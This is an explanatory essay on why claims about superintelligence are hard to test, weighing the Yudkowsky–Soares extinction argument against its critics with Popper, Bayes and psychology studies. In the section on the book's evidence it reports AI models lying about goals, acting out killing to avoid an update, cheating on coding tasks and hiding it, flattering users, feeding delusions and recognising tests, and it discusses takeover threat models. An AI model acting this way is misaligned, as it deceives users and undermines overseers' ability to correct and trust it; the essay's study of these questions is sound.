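# Unfalsifiable claims about future superintelligence: why they persuade and how to assess them

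## What makes a claim about superintelligence hard to test

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers, executives and politicians make large claims about it, and governments have begun to respond. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a public statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded within two weeks by proposing global AI governance measures. Nobody can test such a warning by building a superintelligence and watching what it does without taking the risk the warning describes. Hopeful and dismissive claims about superintelligence are often just as hard to test, though for different reasons.

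Four claims, in the blunt form in which people tend to repeat them, cover most of the dispute:

- Superintelligence will kill everyone.
- Superintelligence will end scarcity.
- Superintelligence is a few years away.
- Machines will never truly understand.

### Two definitions

The definition of superintelligence above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His wording, quoted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), requires an intellect to greatly exceed humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Others use a less demanding definition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A machine that narrowly beat every human at two thirds of cognitive tasks and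 failed at the rest would meet Hardin's definition but fall well short of Bostrom's. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists ways it could happen without extinction, such as permanent stagnation or an advanced state that is dismally and irreparably flawed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but have lost all influence over where civilization goes. So "superintelligence will kill everyone" is a narrower claim than "superintelligence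 will cause an existential catastrophe", and a 50% chance of existential catastrophe does not imply a 50% chance of everyone dying.

### Falsifiability, and who takes the blame for a failed prediction

The best-known account of what makes a claim testable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). A claim is falsifiable, on his account, if it rules out some possible observation. Popper contrasted Einstein's theory with Freud's. General relativity and Newtonian mechanics implied that the sun should shift the light of distant stars by different amounts, so Arthur Eddington's measurement of the shift during a 1919 solar eclipse would count against at least one of them. Popper thought psychoanalysis could not be tested in this way. An analyst can cite repression to explain why a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and sublimation to explain why a man dives in to save the child.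 According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the point generalizes to any behaviour. Popper also demanded that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

Observations can settle some claims in only one direction. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. A single unicorn would prove "unicorns exist", but failing to find one in a particular place doesn't rule out unicorns elsewhere.

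The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields no prediction by itself. A scientist also has to make auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the other theories involved. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the failure alone does not identify which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine thesis.

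The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan turned out not to exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

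Popper accepted that scientists may rescue a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, provided that the change yields new predictions that could fail. The hypothesized planets Neptune and Vulcan both met that condition because astronomers knew where to look for them, so the Vulcan hypothesis could be proved wrong. The same condition applies to AI. Suppose a researcher predicts that a certain kind of AI system will deceive its operators, and a careful test finds no deception. The researcher may say that the system recognized the test or was not yet capable enough. Similarly, an optimist who predicted an economic boom that never came may blame regulation. Any of these explanations could be true, and they deserve attention to the extent that they yield new predictions to test.

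### Four obstacles to a test

Claims about superintelligence are hard to test for four reasons. Some can be confirmed but not refuted, or the reverse. Some can be tested only by the event they predict. Others are too vague to test as stated, and some are untestable in principle.

If someone claims that superintelligence will arrive some day, its arrival would confirm the claim, but no amount of waiting can refute it. The claim that it will never arrive has the opposite problem, since one superintelligent machine would refute it but no amount of waiting can establish it. "A few years away" sounds firmer than "some day", but "a few" has no fixed size, and a speaker who repeats the phrase every year is in effect saying "some day". A specific deadline removes this vagueness. Hardin writes that leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away, which sets a deadline of 2036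 if counted from the release. With an agreed definition of superintelligence as well, the timing claim can be tested like any other forecast.

In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological "singularity", in which accelerating technology transforms human life, was inevitable. Fisher and Severini report that he was surer of the outcome than of the process leading to it, which "cannot yet be predicted" and was in any case "not important". A claim with neither a date nor a mechanism gives an observer nothing to check along the way. Bostrom's more cautious version, which Fisher and Severini also describe, depends on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. This version is easier to test because a long stall in those trends would count against it.

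The claim "Superintelligence will kill everyone" is falsifiable in Popper's sense, since centuries of people living alongside a superintelligence would count heavily against it. But nobody can make that observation without first building a superintelligence, and if the claim is true, nobody will survive to record the result. Bostrom noted in 2002 that such risks leave no opportunity to learn from errors, and that betting on extinction would be foolish because the winner could never collect. Physicists could explode one atomic bomb in a desert and estimate what hundreds would do to cities, but people disagree about whether superintelligence allows any comparable small trial.

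In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known statement of the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a gap between AI too weak to do so and AI strong enough to succeed. They write that "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) doubt that the gap is sharp and expect a long series of intermediate systems from which engineers can learn. They say it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligence and none about earlier systems. The two sides disagree largely about how much people can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones. Sienicki and Sienicki split the road to catastrophe into stages,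 such as the spread of harm and the failure of attempts to stop it. Researchers can study some of these stages without observing the catastrophe itself, although evidence for one stage does not automatically support the rest.

A claim is even harder to test if it predicts existential catastrophe rather than only extinction, because even the predicted event might not settle whether the claim was true. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI. If existential catastrophe is defined by how much of the future's value is actually lost, people living under that regime could not be certain that one had happened, because the regime might still fall.

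The claim "Superintelligence will end scarcity" is too vague to test. Scarcity can mean hunger and homelessness, but in economics it usually means that people want more than there is. In that sense, a world with free food and energy would still have scarcity, because beachfront land would be limited. The claim also doesn't specify who benefits or how soon. Until someone settles these questions, hardly any outcome would clearly contradict it. A statistician could check a more precise claim, such as "Within twenty years of the first superintelligence, no country will have more than 1% of its people going hungry", but only after superintelligence had arrived.

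Müller and Bostrom ran into this kind of vagueness when they surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" and asked instead about a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as a "typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified "most", and said whether they meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. They also asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of such a machine on humanity. On average, respondents gave 24% to "extremely good" and 18% to "extremely bad". The survey included an explanation only for "extremely bad", which was "existential catastrophe". The opposite is called an "existential eucatastrophe", a term Greaves credits to Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, but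 people who promise abundance seldom say what would count as one.

Whether the claim that "machines will never truly understand" can be tested depends mostly on what "truly" means. If a system shows understanding in what it does, a single machine could refute the claim. Researchers have tried to build tests on that basis. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) noted that developers test language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, with exams written for people. They argued that a good mark on such an exam is evidence of understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. They then measured how often models gave correct answers alongside mistakes that no human who grasped the concept would make, and found this pattern in every model and domain they tried. This was a test because the result could have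 come out differently, though later models may do better or worse.

Some people treat understanding as entirely separate from performance. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) offers a self-described semi-formal proof that language models cannot really understand their dialogues, "no matter how intelligent, fluent and sophisticated" they seem, because they only read texts and one must understand the world before one can understand language. A related argument, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Stevan Harnad, compares such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to more words. A critic can attack the premises, or point out that a particular system learned from more than text. But no conversation with a model trained only on text, however impressive, could count against the conclusion, so in this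 form the claim is untestable in principle. This may not be a fault, since Popper himself thought that untestable ideas could be enlightening. It helps to ask which notion of understanding the speaker has in mind, since a machine can satisfy one and fail another, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes clear.

These obstacles need not be permanent. Popper's example was Copernicus, whose sun-centred system at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it; astronomers later found ways to test it. Progress in AI has likewise made it possible to test several claims about what machines could never do. The claim that no computer would ever beat the world chess champion was open until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Somebody might once have said that a machine could never read between the lines. Today, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, language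 models can often infer that people who praise a colleague only for punctuality may not think highly of that colleague. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 people who answered a poll said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Engineers can work through those aspects one at a time. But a sceptic who dismisses each success as not *true* understanding has replaced a testable claim with one that no machine could refute.

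### Degrees of belief

Evidence rarely refutes a claim strictly, and most evidence about superintelligence falls far short of doing so. Philosophers and forecasters therefore also treat probability as a degree of belief. Bostrom describes it as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence available now. In this sense, a cave is dangerous if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside, even if the cave turns out to be empty.

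Bayes' rule describes how a degree of belief should change with evidence. In terms of odds it reads:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Prior odds are the odds you give a claim before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds you give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

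Suppose you think there is a one in four chance that your train is cancelled, which is odds of 1 to 3. You arrive at the station and find the platform empty. Suppose the probability of an empty platform is 90% if the train is cancelled and 15% if it is running. The likelihood ratio is 90/15, or 6, so your odds become 6 to 3, and the probability of a cancellation rises from a quarter to two thirds. A friend who started at 1 to 30, because this line hardly ever cancels trains, sees the same platform and accepts the same ratio, but ends at 6 to 30, a probability of one in six. If you both notice that it is raining, and rain is equally likely whether or not the train runs, the ratio is 1 and neither of you should change your odds.

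Refutation in Popper's sense is the extreme case, in which a claim rules out an observation that then occurs. The likelihood ratio is then zero, and so are the posterior odds, whatever the prior was. The Duhem-Quine thesis explains why this seldom happens. As long as an auxiliary assumption might be at fault, the observation is merely improbable. At the other extreme, if every possible observation is just as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, the ratio is always 1, and no evidence can change the odds.

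Suppose two people watch an AI system behave well for a year and still disagree about whether its successors will kill everyone. They may have started from different priors, or they may disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a year of good behaviour is if the successors will be safe than if they won't be. Telling which is much easier if each person wrote down a ratio before the year began.

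## How predictions about superintelligence avoid being tested

Claims about superintelligence are hard to test partly because nobody has built one, and the way people word and defend their claims often makes testing harder. Five habits account for most of this added difficulty. Pessimists (who expect a catastrophe), optimists (who expect superintelligence to go well) and sceptics (who doubt that it is near or that machines can really think) all have them. People fall into these habits honestly and sometimes with good reason, so finding one doesn't show that a claim is false. But each habit removes an observation that might have counted against the claim.

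### Missing and moving dates

Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for the catastrophe they predict. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that some things about the future are easy to predict and others hard, and that the arrival date of dangerous AI is hard. They cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb was six years away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, takes the same position in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* It expects the timing to stay uncertain "until ASI [artificial superintelligence] is imminent, or until it already exists". On that view, years without a catastrophe are not evidence against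 the prediction, however many pass.

Szilard's example is a fair defence of warnings without a date. But physicists in 1939 could measure whether uranium gave off neutrons when it split, which a chain reaction requires. An undated warning is much easier to assess if it comes with a test like that.

Optimists tend to give loose dates. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Counting in days sounds exact, but two thousand days would end in 2030 and five thousand in 2038. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In 2026 he expected "powerful AI" in "much less than 5 years". Both statements could be true, but if 2027 ends without such an AI, only the earlier one will look wrong.

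Changing a predicted date isn't always a way to avoid being tested. Between 2021 and 2023, the community estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033. Metaculus keeps a record, so anyone can see how far the forecast moved and in which direction. Memory is less reliable than a record like this. MIRI reports that Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, while the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives his forecast as a thousand years.

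In 1903 the *New York Times* guessed that building a flying machine that really flew might take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. The guess was badly wrong, but events could at least refute it.

### Words that change their meaning

A firm date is little use if the forecaster can decide afterwards what the forecast meant. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, but there is no agreed test for it. In 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". In August 2026 he told *Time* that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI, but that he expected the company to have an internal system worthy of the name by the end of the year. This forecast has a deadline, but Altman also decides whether the label fits, and outsiders can't inspect an internal system to check.

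Sceptics can do the same with words such as "understand" or "recognize". In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that scientists had "no hard evidence" that current technology could do even some of the brain's simpler tasks, such as recognizing irony. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI systems had often been able to identify irony and sarcasm since at least late 2024. The claim was testable, but it would stop being so if a defender said that spotting irony in a text is not *true* recognition.

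The pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems "alien" drives. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues called this a red herring, arguing that an AI could be dangerous without being alien, as long as its preferences differed from those of humanity as a whole. That may well be the better argument, but it is a different one. Evidence that AI systems think much like people would count against the claim about alien drives but not against the commenter's claim. A pessimist who switches from the first claim to the second when such evidence appears avoids having the first one tested.

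### A line between present and future systems

Today's AI can teach people about superintelligence only if the lessons carry over, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that they will. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another part of the supplement, they suggest that this knowledge may "get wiped out when the AIs start self-modifying", or when a breakthrough produces AI unlike current language models. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the supplement, they argue that developers can never thoroughly test their techniques for alignment (getting an AI to want what its developers intend) in the conditions that matter, however "empirical" the work on weaker systems may feel. If so, years of good behaviour by weaker systems are little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

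Barnett and colleagues reject this line but draw one of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares see jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its rules, as a sign of how strange these systems are beneath the surface. Barnett and colleagues reply that "these examples show little about what to expect from future superintelligent AIs", because they see no reason to think such AIs will face inputs chosen to trip them up. But people already try to jailbreak each new model within hours of its release, and it isn't obvious why they wouldn't try the same with a superintelligence.

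So each side has set aside present-day evidence that favors the other. This can be reasonable, because a test on a weak system may not carry over to a strong one. But predictions remain easier to test if whoever sets the evidence aside says beforehand which lessons should carry over and which shouldn't.

### Explanations that come after the results

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour that, they write, "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". They compiled the list after the incidents, so a reader can't tell whether the theory would have picked out these six beforehand. They also write that it is "not in tension with" the theory for AI systems to be useful to most people most of the time, so both good and bad behaviour fit the theory.

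Other researchers had also seen similar failures long before, without any theory of alien drives. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used this point to argue against crediting MIRI with foreseeing how modern AI would go wrong. A 1998 paper described a simulated cyclist that received rewards for riding towards a goal but no penalties for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A 2004 paper described a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track, and learned to go forwards and backwards along the same straight stretch.

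The paper about the cyclist came out in 1998, two years before MIRI was founded. When a modern system cheats on a coding task, this supports the old and widely held view that a machine trained on rewards may find unintended ways to earn them. It gives much less support to the further claim that such machines will one day kill everyone, because people who reject that claim also expected cheating.

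### Harms that fail to appear

If a predicted harm doesn't happen, the people who warned of it can say that the warning worked. Before 1 January 2000, engineers spent years repairing software that might have misread the new date. Little broke, and people still disagree about how much the repairs prevented. Nobody can yet say this of the extinction claim, because no superintelligence has existed.

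But S.K.'s point-by-point reply to Barnett and colleagues, published on the forum LessWrong, already contains a related defence. It quotes Yudkowsky on the psychotic episodes that chatbots seem to have set off in some users. Yudkowsky sees a decent chance that companies will get these episodes under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". If a patch only ever hides the problem, no successful patch can count as evidence against the theory.

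Optimists such as Barnett and colleagues write that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company deployed them, observed problems and fixed them. This probably explains some of the improvement. But GPT-1 could barely follow an instruction, so some of the improvement must come from greater ability, which would have made later models more obedient even if nobody had been looking for safety problems.

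Comparing systems that were trained differently can help to separate these explanations. S.K. cites an August 2025 investigation by Tim Hua, which found that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was the least likely of the models tested to induce psychosis. Its developers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on criticizing its own work, not on flattering users. One model is weak evidence, but if a dozen models trained this way did better than their rivals, and continued to do so in unfamiliar situations, it would be harder to maintain that the training had merely hidden the problem.

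### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The dispute between Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics involves most of these habits. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its central claim in full. The claim is conditional: if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

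The argument starts with gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train AI instead of writing its goals by hand. The procedure makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside a network so that its outputs score better. This training selects for behaviour, and many different drives could produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced a species that likes ice cream and invented birth control. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated, practically impossible to predict, and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

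Such an AI could be helpful as long as helpfulness happened to serve its preferences. Once it was more powerful than humanity, it would pursue whatever it preferred to being helpful, and people would die as a side effect. Any solution would have to work the first time it faced an AI strong enough to kill everyone.

In ordinary use, a system that truly wanted to help would look just like one with stranger drives. So the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* turns to edge cases, and this is where the six lines of evidence come in:

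- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a fictional scenario that Anthropic devised, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding problems. One user reported that it apologized when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
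- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots fed some users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the last of these as especially clear. The models will explain, when asked in the abstract, that encouraging a delusion is harmful, but they do it anyway, so being able to identify friendly behavior is evidently not enough to make a system friendly.

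### The charge that the theory makes no predictions

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open their November 2025 essay by noting that critics say the founders' work will destroy the world. They stand to lose money if governments act on the conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their reputations on that conclusion. These interests are a reason to look closely at which evidence each side chose, though they don't settle who is right.

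Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it offers nothing to test on earlier systems. They complain that the book's chapter on why AI would go wrong contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and almost no research. They also think the theory does imply a natural prediction, and that this prediction has failed. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, often with new tools attached, yet people rarely if ever catch these systems plotting to kill everyone.

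Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train their models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning could explain away anyone's behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out that people have long experience of colleagues and cookies, and that no one trained the colleague to look generous. Barnett and colleagues are still right that the possibility of pretence is not itself evidence of it.

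Barnett and colleagues then argue that the six lines of evidence fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives, because all of the behaviours are distinctly human. Hitler, for example, was a real person. They add that the behaviours are rare.

It is hard to think of a behaviour that the "human drives" reading would rule out. People have blackmailed, cheated, flattered, killed and joined cults. S.K. proposes a counterexample: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit, and some Claude models share the fascination. Although that does sound alien, people have founded religions around stranger things, and a determined defender of "human drives" could explain the spirals too. For a fair test, both sides would need to sort a list of possible behaviours into human and alien before anyone knew which would occur.

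Winning this argument might not help the optimists much. S.K. points out that if AI systems did have human drives, keeping them safe might be no easier than keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism. Grok started praising Hitler after an employee instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and on S.K.'s account that instruction was enough, without a deliberate attack. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position between the two camps, granting that the worry about alien drives has "real force" but treating it as less alarming than Yudkowsky does.

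Barnett and colleagues also criticise the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think gradient descent is more like the way people learn. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that gradient descent adjusts those connections using a scoring rule so simple that it could fit in DNA, which leaves developers with much less control than Barnett and colleagues suggest. This part of the dispute can be tested, because developers can train a model to behave in a certain way and then measure how well the behaviour holds up in conditions that were not part of its training.

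### Whether weak systems can settle the question

One reply to the charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns a first critical attempt, when an AI system is first able to take over if it tries. That point will come however gradually AI improves, and tests on weaker systems cannot show how the attempt will go because they cannot fully reproduce the situation. S.K. adds that no existing model could survive without people and so would gain nothing by attacking them, which means both sides should expect to have seen no attacks so far.

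*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every plan for making superintelligence safe has this problem, including the optimists' plan of testing and patching. Whether they rely on theory or experiments, researchers fit their solutions to a world "missing critical feedback" and hope that those solutions will generalize.

Barnett and colleagues expect many AI systems that fall between helpless and all-powerful. Their example of this middle range is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world. Engineers could still correct problems in AI systems with that much power.

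The middle range could supply plenty of evidence and still leave a last step that nobody has tested. How much that step should worry people depends on how different the last systems are from the ones just before them. So the reply establishes that weak systems can't settle the matter, but not that they provide no evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can't consistently claim that they provide none, since they use weak systems as evidence themselves. If misbehaviour in a test makes their theory more probable, good behaviour in the same test has to make it at least slightly less probable. Yudkowsky himself has popularized this rule as "conservation of expected evidence".

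Another reply is that people can sometimes foresee where a process will end without foreseeing its course. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is $2^{-60}$, or about one in a billion billion. Similarly, a chess player facing the best computer program can be sure of losing without being able to guess its moves. Yudkowsky has defended the extinction claim this way.

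Physicists know the half-lives of atoms because they have watched enormous numbers of them decay, and we expect chess programs to beat people because they have done so many times. There is no such record for superintelligence. Theories that predict an outcome usually also predict some of what will happen before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will be next month.

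A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised another objection to the demand for data, arguing that a lack of empirical evidence doesn't refute an argument showing that a future system would be dangerous, because logic is also a way of finding things out. This is fair up to a point, but the book's argument has premises about what training does to a network, and logic alone can't establish those.

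### Falsifiable compared with what?

Some defenders of the pessimists object to the word "unfalsifiable", arguing that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. In their example, a dog is in a burning room, and someone predicts that the fire will spread and kill it. This is a risky prediction relative to the view that the fire will go out, and every minute of spreading flames supports it over that view. But the flames don't yet favor it over the view that the fire will spread and the dog will somehow be fine.

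AI has produced evidence of the first kind. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Results like this count against the view that powerful AI was far away. But they don't favor Yudkowsky and Soares over an optimist who thinks AI will be safe, because both expect it to become powerful.

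Suppose the extinction theory and the optimist's theory give the same probability to everything people will observe before superintelligence arrives. Then each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds between the two theories unchanged. It therefore makes no sense to reject the extinction theory for being untestable and accept the optimist's theory, which has passed no more tests. A critic could still say that extinction was improbable to begin with, but that is a claim about the prior and needs its own defence.

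The objection to this reply is that a theory that allows every outcome is not equivalent to one that rules some out. Nobody can test "the sky will be green tomorrow" or "the sky will not be green tomorrow" today, but looking at the sky tomorrow could refute either one. No observation could ever refute "the sky may or may not be green tomorrow".

This objection is compatible with the relative view. When the sky turns out blue, "not green" does better than "may or may not be green" because it gave a higher probability to what happened, so vagueness counts against a prediction. But the objection limits what the reply can prove, since two theories are equally untested only if they make the same definite predictions about the present. If one rules out something and the other rules out nothing, they already differ, and the first, which could have been wrong, should get credit if its prediction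 holds.

It matters which outcomes each side's theory rules out. The optimists' case depends on developers being able to fix problems through repeated testing and repair. If it is right, developers should not keep training a fault away only to find it again in each more capable model, without ever getting ahead of it. If that happened and optimists kept promising that the next version would fix it, their theory would no longer rule anything out.

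Yudkowsky and Soares write that to learn what a mind will eventually pursue, one has to watch it in "strange and high-pressure environments". If their theory is right, it should therefore be surprising if a series of increasingly capable models behaved well in exactly those environments. They could accept such a run as evidence against their theory. If they replied that training had only hidden the weirdness, neither good nor bad behavior would count against it. Researchers would also have to keep the models from noticing the test, and S.K. thinks the leading models can probably already tell when they are in one.

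## Why people are drawn to beliefs that cannot be refuted

An untestable belief is safe to hold because no result can embarrass the believer. Psychologists have asked whether this safety is part of the attraction. They start from motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a conclusion affects how a person reasons towards it. In an influential 1990 review, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that such reasoning has limits because people want to seem reasonable, to themselves as well as to others. They believe what they like only as far as they can find a justification that might satisfy a neutral observer. If a claim has a deadline and an agreed measure, a wishful believer may run out of justifications when the deadline passes, but an untestable claim leaves much more room to find them.

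### Four experiments on religion and politics

*The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (Friesen, Campbell and Kay, 2015) proposes that people gain two advantages from making their beliefs hard to test. The "offensive" advantage is that they can hold the beliefs with more conviction and attack opponents more harshly. The "defensive" advantage is that they can protect the beliefs when facts threaten them. Two experiments examined each advantage.

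In one experiment, 103 people who ranged from moderately to highly religious read a made-up report of a conference on science and God. One version concluded that nobody would ever prove or disprove God's existence, and the other that evidence would eventually settle the matter. Participants then rated how strongly they held religious beliefs, such as that God was looking out for them. Highly religious people reported stronger belief if they had read that the question was untestable, but moderately religious people did not. No group read a neutral version, so the experiment can't show whether untestability strengthened belief or the prospect of a test weakened it. *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications* (Fradera, 2015) describes the result as believers wavering, which is the second interpretation.

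In the second experiment, held in 2013, 179 Americans rated President Obama's performance in five areas, including job creation and foreign policy. About half first read a reminder that data could help settle some of these questions. In *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, Campbell and Friesen (2015) report that the reminder reduced the gap between supporters' and opponents' ratings by about 40%. Most of the change came from opponents, who rated Obama less harshly. The reminder had no statistically significant effect on supporters, according to SBS's *We like it when our beliefs can't be disproven*. The result is therefore better evidence that such reminders moderate critics' ratings than that they moderate everyone's.

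The third experiment tested whether people use untestable beliefs to defend their religion. In it, 117 religious people read a passage about the discovery of the Higgs boson. Some read that the discovery undermined religion, and others that it was compatible with religion. All of them then rated the importance of ten reasons for believing in God. Seven were hard to test, such as "Living a moral life would be impossible without God", while the other three appealed to evidence such as archaeology. Highly religious people gave more weight to the untestable reasons if they had read that the discovery undermined religion. Their ratings of the testable reasons did not change, according to Science on Religion's *When being unfalsifiable is a good thing*.

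In the fourth experiment, 124 supporters and 50 opponents of same-sex marriage read one of two fake news articles. One reported that children raised by same-sex couples did as well as other children, and the other that they did worse. Participants then rated, on a four-point scale, whether the legality of same-sex marriage and the quality of same-sex parenting were matters of fact or of opinion. According to Pacific Standard's *Facts?*, people on each side were more likely to call the issue a matter of opinion if the article had gone against them. How well children fare is at least partly a factual question, so some participants were reclassifying it depending on the answer they had read. But only about 25 opponents would have read each article, which is a small sample for the finding about their side.

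None of these experiments concerned AI, and nobody appears to have published a replication of them. This is a serious gap, because similar experiments have failed to replicate. In 2012 the psychologists Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan reported in *Science* that prompting people to think analytically reduced their religious belief. *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)* (Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues, 2017) repeated one of those experiments with 941 people and found a negligible difference of 0.07 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

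People can evidently be very sure of something while accepting that little could test it. In *Folk Epistemology of Factual, Political, and Religious Beliefs* (Christner, 2017), participants picked out statements they were very certain were true and then answered questions about them. They regarded their religious and political beliefs as less verifiable and less falsifiable than their factual ones. This doesn't show that untestability made them sure.

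We do not know whether people treat "superintelligence will kill everyone" more like a factual belief or a political one. A researcher could find out by adapting the first experiment for a group of convinced pessimists. Half would read that a test in the next two years could settle the question, and the other half would read that nothing could settle it before superintelligence arrives. The same experiment would work on optimists, and on sceptics who believe that machines will never truly understand.

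### What a belief about superintelligence can offer

Friesen, Campbell and Kay suggest that testing a belief becomes risky when it provides "meaning or self-worth". Beliefs about superintelligence can provide both. Someone who expects a catastrophe may feel that their work could help save the species, and may find friends and a career among people who agree. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure every disease has less reason to fear death, and perhaps less reason to worry about other problems they expect it to solve soon. Sceptics can also benefit, by no longer worrying about AI and by feeling that they saw through the hype. A translator or programmer may like to think that no machine really understands their work.

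Motivated reasoning explains hopeful beliefs about superintelligence more easily than fearful ones. Hardly anyone wants their children to die, so a motivated belief in extinction would have to depend on side benefits, such as feeling important or belonging to a group. Those benefits may be large for someone who works full-time on AI risk, but someone outside the field who reads about the danger and loses sleep over it gets very little of them.

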